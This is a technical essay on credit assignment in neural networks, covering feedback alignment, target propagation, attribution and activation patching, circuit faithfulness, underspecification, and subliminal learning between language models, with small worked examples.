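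Random movement that is harmless on the training task might still damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way on Countdown steadily lost an earlier skill, and that their parameters moved about 1,000 times as far as with GRPO. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* attributes those losses to overfitting on small training sets, and finds that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings. So far, moving a long way does not appear to cause forgetting by itself. However, a parameter change that leaves the Countdown score the same can still affect translation or arithmetic, so researchers have to test those abilities separately during training.

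### Sending errors back through different weights

Most networks trained on examples have an error for every output, which is much more informative than a single score. Backpropagation carries the vector of output errors e to the last hidden layer by multiplying it by Wᵀ, the transpose of the output weight matrix. In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) replaced Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B and called the method feedback alignment.

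A small step still lowers the loss as long as the signal Be is within 90° of the correct signal Wᵀe. At the start of training, the angle between them averages about 90°, so the random feedback doesn't help. The angle then shrinks because the forward weights change in a way that makes the feedback useful.

A network with one input fixed at 1, one linear hidden unit and one linear output shows how a fixed feedback weight can train a hidden unit. Both forward weights start at 0, the target is 1, the feedback weight is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first step the error is 1, so the feedback changes the hidden unit's incoming weight to −0.1. The output weight stays at 0 because the hidden activation was 0. On the second step the hidden activation is −0.1, and the delta rule changes the output weight to −0.01. The output weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback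 changes the hidden unit in a direction that reduces the error. The two negative weights multiply to give a positive output, which rises towards 1. With a feedback weight of 1, both forward weights would become positive and the network would learn to produce the same output.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units reached an average error of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. But Lansdell and colleagues point out that feedback alignment fails in convolutional networks (the usual design for images), in very deep networks and in networks with a narrow layer. When they used it to train a network to compress digits into two hidden units and reconstruct them, those two units didn't separate the digits at all.

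One solution is to learn the feedback weights with node perturbation. Adding noise to the activations gives rough estimates of the gradient, and the feedback weights are trained to predict those estimates from the output errors. Because the feedback weights are learned over many trials, the noise averages out in them instead of directly affecting each update to the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network trained this way reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% with backpropagation and 72.4% with fixed random feedback.

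The feedback weights may not need to be exact. Etter describes sign symmetry, in which each feedback weight matches only the sign of the corresponding forward weight. In some cases it came close to backpropagation on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Where researchers can also run backpropagation, they can check any of these methods by measuring the angle between its signal and the backpropagation signal in each layer. If the angle stays near 90°, the layer is getting no useful direction.

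### Giving each layer its own target

Target propagation sends back desired activations instead of errors. Each layer has a learned function that approximately inverts the layer above, turning that layer's target into a target for the layer itself. The layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activation closer to its target.

Mistakes in the reverse function can produce bad targets. Suppose a layer's activation is 1, the next layer doubles it to 2, and the learned reverse function multiplies by 0.4 instead of 0.5. If 2 is already the right value for the next layer, the reverse function still gives a target of 0.8, which would spoil a correct activation. Difference target propagation corrects for this. If h is the layer's activation, u is the next layer's activation, t is the next layer's target and g is the reverse function, the layer's target becomes

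h + g(t) − g(u)

When t and u are both 2, the target is now 1, as it should be. If t is 3, the target is 1 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.4, close to the ideal 1.5.

Local losses train a network without sending anything back between layers. Each layer gets a small classifier that predicts the label from that layer's activations, and the layer learns only from that classifier's error. The computer can update a layer immediately and doesn't have to store activations for a later backward pass. However, a feature may be useful only to later layers. Suppose the task is to detect whether an odd number of four binary inputs are on. A good first layer might check whether exactly one of the first two is on, and do the same for the last two. Neither result alone predicts the label better than chance, so the error from a simple local classifier provides little signal for learning them. When this failure occurs, early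 layers predict the label fairly well but the full network stops improving.

In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested how well feedback alignment and target propagation scaled. Many versions worked well on MNIST but did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Etter reports that difference target propagation, with a better rule for training the feedback weights, has since come increasingly close to backpropagation on image classification using the same network designs. Another version keeps the feedback weights constant and often does better than the standard version. Etter still describes backpropagation as the state of the art for training artificial networks.

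### Treating an on-off unit as if it had a slope

Sometimes on-off units are the only obstacle, and every other slope in the network is available. The straight-through estimator keeps the on-off response in the forward pass but treats the slope as 1 in the backward pass. A programmer can write the unit's output as

h = x + stop-gradient(step(x) − x)

where step(x) is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The stop-gradient lets a value pass forward but blocks the learning signal on the way back. In the forward pass the two x's cancel, leaving step(x). In the backward pass only the first x carries a signal, so the slope is 1.

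This estimator takes a single backward pass and adds no random noise, but its signal can be systematically wrong. Suppose the network's output is 3h and the target is 1. With the unit off, the output is 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient at h is −3, so the estimator raises x until the unit switches on. The output is then 3 and the loss is 2, so the signal reverses and pushes x back down. The unit keeps switching on and off, although leaving it off would be better. A policy gradient would avoid this mistake on average, because it uses the actual losses with the unit on and off.

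### What a learner has to assume about its results

All these methods depend on knowing which result belongs to which action or change. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that this makes learning to act harder than learning to predict. Someone who makes a wrong prediction finds out the right answer, while someone who acts and gets a reward faces Minsky's problem of dividing the credit and doesn't find out what a different action would have earned. Demski compares this to a company with falling profits, which can respond sensibly only because it has some understanding of how sales, costs and product quality affect profits.

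A wrong assumption about timing can prevent learning. Suppose the unit that fires at random receives each reward one trial late but still combines it with its current firing. Current firing is independent of the previous trial's reward, so the average estimate is 0. The parameters fluctuate, but the unit never learns to fire more often.

Policy gradients can credit a reward to every earlier action, because the noise from actions that had nothing to do with the reward averages to zero. Demski accepts this, but points out that the averaging works only if the learner repeatedly gets into similar situations. The averaging can also be very slow. With no baseline, if the unit's estimate credits 100 firings for a reward that only one of them earned, its variance is 199 times as large as when it credits only the right one.

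Researchers usually make the problem easier by dividing experience into episodes, such as separate games of chess, and assuming that the rewards in one episode come only from actions in that episode. They can also train a second component, called a critic, to predict future reward, and then credit an action if the prediction rises after it. Demski sees this as evidence that learning to act may need a separate part that learns to predict, though he calls the idea conjectural.

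Keeping those two parts separate makes it harder for useless components to collect credit. In the "bucket brigade", a scheme from John Holland's early learning systems, rules passed some of their reward back to the rules that had activated them, so useless rules could collect credit just by activating useful ones. A predictor that learns only from what actually happens is less vulnerable to this problem.

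The examples support a weaker claim than Demski's. The unit that fires at random can learn without predicting anything, as long as each reward is matched to the right firing and the situation repeats. Demski treats biological evolution as a counterexample, since reproductive success acts directly on genomes without any predictive model, but he adds that artificial evolution still needs someone to decide what counts as success. Evolution strategies trained language models without a critic, but the researchers still chose the score, gave every copy the same problems, and knew which copy had earned each score.

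## Measuring which hidden components mattered

Asking which hidden components mattered can mean asking which ones produced a particular output or which ones training is about to change, and the answers can differ. In the network with two hidden units, unit 1 supplies the whole output of 2. The target was 1, so training lowers unit 1's weights. If the target were 2, unit 1 would still supply the whole output, but the error would be zero and training would change nothing. Conversely, an active unit whose outgoing weight is 0 adds nothing to the output, but training may still be about to change that weight, because its gradient is the output's error signal times the unit's activation.

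### Reading an update as words

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has two weight matrices with a row of hidden units between them. The attention heads and the MLP each add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, developed a way to read what a training step is about to write into an MLP. If xᵢ is the vector entering a weight matrix at token i and δᵢ is the learning signal at the matrix's output, the gradient for the whole matrix is

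∂E/∂W = Σᵢ xᵢᵀ δᵢ

This is the earlier rule for a single weight (signal times activation), summed over the prompt's tokens. A matrix may have millions of entries, but a ten-token prompt produces only ten pairs of vectors to examine.

Katz and colleagues turned learning signals into words using the "logit lens", which earlier researchers had applied to activations. The lens multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next tokens. Because gradient descent subtracts the gradient, an update promotes the tokens that the lens ranks lowest.

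In one example, Katz and colleagues computed the update that would make GPT-2 answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the vector that entered it, which the lens decodes as "team". This changes how strongly the hidden units respond when a similar vector arrives. The update to the second matrix moves the output of those units towards "Paris". They call this mechanism "imprint and shift". Across many prompts, most tokens contributed almost nothing to the update. The largest signals were at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the last token about a quarter to halfway up the network.

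They tested this account by editing GPT-2 XL without a backward pass, adding the product of the last token's input and the target word's vector to the second matrix of one layer. Over 1,000 edits, this changed the model's answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods. However, the edits carried over to paraphrases less well than those made with ROME, one of the established methods, and were less specific to the fact being edited. So the account captures how a single update changes an answer, but only part of how a model learns a fact.

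The analysis also covers only one prompt at a time and only plain gradient descent. Common training methods such as Adam rescale each parameter's step, so the actual update can differ from the gradient. "Paris" appears in these gradients because it is the target, even though the model did not produce it. Finding out what produced the model's own answer requires an attribution score.

### Scoring the two hidden units

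The simplest score for hidden unit j is the gradient at its activation, ∂E/∂yⱼ. By this score, unit 2 outranks unit 1 even though it is switched off. Multiplying by the activation fixes that:

gradient times activation = yⱼ ∂E/∂yⱼ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. They called the method integrated gradients. It needs a baseline, a reference point that stands for the absence of whatever is being scored. They scored inputs, such as the pixels of an image compared with a black image, but the formula also works for a layer of hidden units. If y′ is the baseline activation,

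integrated gradients = (yⱼ − yⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∂E/∂yⱼ dα

where the gradient is taken at y′ + α(y − y′), a point that moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations as α goes from 0 to 1.

On the two-unit network, with a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with the unit minus loss without it | 0 | 0 |

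Gradient times activation implies that removing unit 1 would lower the loss by 2, which is impossible because the entire loss is 0.5. Removing the unit actually leaves the loss unchanged, because the output falls from 2 to 0 and both values are 1 away from the target of 1.

The error arises because the gradient changes as the activation goes from 1 to 0. If a is unit 1's activation, the loss is ½(2a − 1)² and its slope is 4a − 2. The slope is 2 at the actual activation of 1, 0 at 0.5, and −2 at 0. Gradient times activation applies the slope of 2 to the whole range. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the range and correctly gives 0.

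Unit 1 was active and affected the output despite its score of zero. If the researcher scores the network's output instead of its loss, the slope is 2 everywhere, and both gradient times activation and integrated gradients give unit 1 a score of 2. Removing the unit lowers the output by 2, which is the whole output, but leaves the loss unchanged.

### How the baseline and the path affect the score

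Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in the output between the baseline and the actual case. Plain gradients lack even the weaker property that an input gets a nonzero score when changing it alone changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

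Completeness doesn't make each score equal to the effect of removing that component. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The first activation is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives the other 0. But setting either activation to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages each activation's effect over the possible orders of switching them on, gives each a score of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

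Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. Their score, called conductance, moves the network's input from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and records how much of the effect passes through the hidden unit:

conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂E/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

With a baseline input of (0, 0), both units in the example have a conductance of 0. With a baseline of (0, 1), unit 1 has a conductance of 0.875 and unit 2 has a conductance of −1.5. Unit 2 is on at this baseline and makes the output much too high. As the first input rises from 0 to 1, unit 2 switches off at the halfway point, which lowers the loss. Unit 1's activation rises at the same time, which raises the loss. The two conductances add up to −0.625, which equals the change in the loss from 1.125 to 0.5.

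*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance equals integrating gradients at the hidden layer along the path that the activations follow as the input changes. In the example, a straight line between the same two sets of activations gives different scores, 1.25 and −1.875, which also add up to −0.625. Completeness therefore can't be used to choose between the paths. Reports should always state a score's baseline and path, and a conclusion that holds for only one reasonable baseline is weak.

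### Patching activations from another prompt

For language models, a second prompt that differs in one detail is often a more informative baseline than a blank one. A common test, indirect object identification, uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measures how the answer changes. Both prompts require English grammar and a name, so the comparison isolates the components that determine which name the model gives.

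Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that copying activations from the correct prompt into the other prompt finds components that are sufficient for the right answer, while copying them in the reverse direction finds components that are necessary. Suppose the model gets the right answer if either of two heads works. Copying either head's activation from the correct prompt into the other prompt changes the answer, so both heads look important. Copying either one in the reverse direction has no effect, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, patching a single head changes the answer only in the reverse direction.

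*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends measuring a patch's effect on the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, before the model converts those scores into probabilities. According to the paper, probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and log-probabilities can't distinguish a patch that promotes only the right answer from one that promotes several answers at once.

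Each patch needs its own run of the model, which quickly becomes expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (yⱼ from the other prompt − yⱼ) ∂E/∂yⱼ

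If the patched-in activation is zero, this estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so it has the same weakness. In the two-unit network, patching from the input (0, 1) sets each unit's activation to 0.5. For unit 1, the estimated change in the loss is −1 and the actual change is −0.5. For unit 2, the estimate is 1.5 and the actual change is 2.625.

Nanda found that attribution patching worked well on GPT-2 Small for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. The method uses a linear estimate, which suits small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching (r = 0.089) on π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. The method's success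 on one model is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another.

### Repairing saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, where the gradient is near zero at the current activation but larger further away. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two tokens, and the weight on the first is the sigmoid of a score. At a score of 6 the weight is 0.9975, and at −6 it is 0.0025. Because the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, attribution patching estimates that moving the score from 6 to −6 lowers the weight by about 0.03. The actual drop is more than 30 times larger.

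AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes, even when it covers every query and key (the vectors that determine the attention weights).

The other problem is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, to −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the signal through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, which raises the component's average. This makes the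 component harder to overlook, but the average is no longer a good estimate of the total effect. In a test on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, most of the improvement came from the attention fix.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over several points on a path between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that this still scores every component at once, because the path runs between the inputs and all the activations change together along it. The scores can therefore differ from the effect of patching one component while the others stay the same.

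Relevance patching also uses a single backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. One common rule uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input instead of its slope. If an input of 2 gives an output of 1 on a flat part of the curve, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 0.5, so the unit still gets credit. *RelP* (2025) found that, across eight models, relevance patching matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where Nanda had found the linear estimate weakest.

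Under such rules, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw in methods that explain inputs. It seems less serious for hidden components, since a researcher who studies them wants to know how a particular network computes its answer.

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, avoid some of the curvature by holding parts of the network fixed. For a given prompt, the method keeps the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors at their observed values, and replaces the MLPs with a separately trained set of more interpretable features. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, so the graph gives it exactly. But because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended where they did. The two-unit network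 has the same trade-off. With unit 1 held on and unit 2 held off, the output is the sum of the two inputs. This is correct for the input (1, 1), where the output is 2, but for (0, 1) it gives 1 instead of 2.5.

### Correcting the estimate with curvature or a few exact tests

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to curvature in the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in a unit's activation, their correction adds

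½ δ² ∂²E/∂yⱼ²

to the estimate. When unit 1 is removed in the example, δ is −1 and the second derivative is 4, so the correction is 2. Added to the original estimate of −2, it gives the right answer of 0. The correction is exact here because the loss is a quadratic function of the activation. In a real network the curvature also changes along the way, so Zhang and Wang split a large patch into several smaller steps. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects:

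| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse.

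Zhang and Wang argue that earlier repairs fail because they use only the curvature at the component itself, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters. But their comparison leaves out AtP\* and relevance patching because those methods score different units, so it doesn't show that their correction is better than either.

A large correction relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. In the example the ratio is 2 / 2 = 1, so curvature could cancel the whole effect. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

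A different approach is to measure a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They therefore patched a small sample of components, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the components they hadn't measured. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

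Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned from a few earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in estimates of a component's average effect on factual recall, without new measurements. The curvature correction helped Llama-3.1-8B least on this task, but the two results concern different quantities. An average over many prompts can be accurate even when the estimates for single prompts are not.

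### Testing whether the components work together

Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee that the best-scoring ones can do the task together. Researchers call a set of components and connections a circuit, and consider it faithful if it behaves like the full model when they replace the activations of everything outside it.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. Researchers had already found a circuit for indirect object identification by hand. The smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained at least 90% of its components had a faithfulness of 0%. On a grammar task, the attribution-patching circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked one crucial connection, from the input to the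 first MLP.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuit-finding methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. In a separate test of methods for finding meaningful variables in activations, features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into simpler parts) did no better than individual neurons.

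The choice of replacement activations strongly affects the results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits in Llama 3.1 models by how far their behaviour differs from the full model's across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Attribution patching averaged 0.08 with activations from a contrasting prompt and 0.15 with mean activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

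### Checking the scores

Comparing scores with ablation is the most direct check, but it can favour the wrong method. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) one at a time from an image classifier. The effect of removal had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance. They argued that removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient, which gives gradient times activation an advantage. Conductance did better when they used each score to choose five filters and trained a small classifier on each set, with 68.9% accuracy compared with 56.9% for gradient times activation.

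Ablation can also underestimate the importance of a component that has a backup. GPT-2 Small contains attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When researchers remove one of them, other heads change their behaviour and take over its role, so the answer hardly changes. Removing several components together can reveal the backup.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check, which is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the scores again. Scores that barely change can't be measuring what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of highlighting parts of an image, failed this test when they randomised the upper layers. Using a unit's activation as its score would fail for the same reason. In the two-unit network, changing unit 1's outgoing weight from 2 to −0.7 reverses its effect on the output, but its activation is still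 1. The check can only rule methods out. For example, gradient times activation responds to the weights but still gives the wrong answer for the loss in the original example.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems also require a moderately varied class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy.

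A complete method's score for a hidden unit can fail to predict how a small change in the unit's activation will affect the loss. For example, two networks might each have a layer with one hidden unit. As the unit's activation rises from 0 to 1, the loss in the first network starts at 0.5, falls to 0 halfway, and returns to 0.5. In the second network, the loss starts at 0.5, rises to 1 halfway, and returns to 0.5. Any complete method must give the unit a score of 0 in both networks, because the loss starts and ends at the same value. Yet raising the activation slightly above 1 increases the loss in the first network and decreases it in the second.

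The theorems concern what these methods can guarantee, so they don't show that every score is wrong on every network. They also don't rule out running the network with a slightly higher activation, and they don't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient gives the right answer to this question, 2 in the original network and −2 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has defined the task concretely, repeated runs of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods.

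A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. A computer has checked the proof, which confirms the logic but not whether the assumptions fit a given model. The result mainly casts doubt on claims about which features matter in general, and researchers can still test what one trained network does.

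Attribution can still help decide which components to test. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effects and then patch them one by one from the top, which removes false positives. To look for important components that the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be. Developers who use an attribution score as a training penalty also need to check by intervention that lowering the score reduces the model's dependence on the component.

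## What outcome training leaves undecided inside a network

The best case for training on outputs alone starts with backpropagation, which gives every parameter that affects the loss a gradient, however small, and so pushes down any computation that makes the answers worse. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes useless computation. At the family-tree network's rate of 0.2% per change, a weight with no other signal would lose 95% of its size over 1,500 changes. And if the training examples cover every situation the network will meet, two networks with the same outputs are equally good to use, whatever happens inside them.

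This argument works for computation that does harm or does nothing, but it doesn't cover a choice between two computations that help equally. If the loss is the same all along a path from one solution to the other, the gradient has no component along that path. If the loss is higher between them, training usually stays with whichever solution it reaches first.

### Two features that always agree

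Suppose a linear unit has two inputs that are equal in every training example, and the target equals them too. If x is their shared value, the loss is

E = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² x²

Suppose a linear unit with weights w₁ and w₂ receives the same value x on both inputs and is trained to output x, with half the squared error as the loss. Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x² for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1). Both trained units predict perfectly when the two inputs are equal, but if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.9.

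In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such data can't distinguish the predictors because they contain the same correlations between features as the training data. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

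D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the loss favours the wrong solution. For example, one skin lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that wasn't in the photograph, so the most accurate classifier on that data would use the ink. Every training run should then have the same defect, whereas runs of an underspecified pipeline can differ.

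More varied data can fix this. Even one example in which the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the target is 1 breaks the tie in favour of (1, 0), though the correction may be very slow. If one example in 1,000 is of this kind and the rest have both inputs at 1, gradient descent moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) towards (1, 0) about 4,000 times more slowly than it first brought their sum to 1. The average loss at (0.5, 0.5) is only about 0.0001, so a developer could easily conclude that training had finished.

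### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks that answer every possible question correctly can still differ internally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around at 59 as hours wrap around at 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around a circle, and the paper describes two ways of adding numbers arranged like this.

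In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

In the Pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 10 and 3, and also for 6 and 7, that line passes halfway between 12 and 1. Identifying the line requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. However, numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre whatever their sum is. This weakness appears in the score that each method gives to a possible answer c:

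Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all its circles.

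The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In another network with perfect accuracy, the score of the right answer depended much less on a − b, as the Clock formula predicts.

This interpretation is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two trained networks and examined whole groups of hidden units instead of single ones. In both networks, over 99% of the variation in a group's inputs lay in two dimensions and formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one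 abstract algorithm in both, despite low-level differences.

The case for two separate algorithms is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, although the measured difference in the scores remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clearer contrast in a network that had no attention and received the two numbers side by side. It formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions instead of a disc. So the same task can produce different internal geometry, but how different two solutions are depends on the level of description.

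### A skull drawn by two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes the internals easy to inspect.

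The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections between generations. The researchers converted the skull network into an equivalent layered one, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

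In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with unrelated features.

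To check whether the trained network has tidy features spread across many units, Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of units and moved the weights in random directions. The disorder remained, as it did in networks of ordinary ReLU units. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, but published all the others.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. The Picbreeder network went through many intermediate images, human choices and changes of structure, while the other network was trained only on the finished skull. Its task never required it to draw another face, so storing the two halves separately didn't hurt its performance. The detailed comparisons also cover only three images. The researchers also report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence about models whose answers are all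 correct, because the outputs differed and each question was tried only three times, on a model from 2020.

The skull shows that networks with identical behaviour can still differ in ways that matter in practice. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent on observed data but different under intervention. Developers can ignore the difference if they only run the network, but not if they plan to edit it or train it further.

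### Traits that no label mentions

Outcome training can also change traits that its loss never measures. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to the preference, and trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

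Their experiment on handwritten digits is easier to analyse. The teacher network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs without labels, and it trains only on the ten. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the original student classified over 50% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it never saw a digit in training.

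Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. The argument is short for a single extra output h and one small step. Let g be the gradient of h with respect to the parameters at the starting point, and let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters. The teacher's h then changes by about g · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To match the new value, the student changes its parameters by η (g · Δ) g. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

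η (g · Δ) g · Δ = η (g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The teacher's step followed the digit loss downhill, so to a first approximation the student's step lowers that loss or leaves it the same. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different gradient, and its h differs from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the digits. The overlap is then no longer a square and can have either sign.

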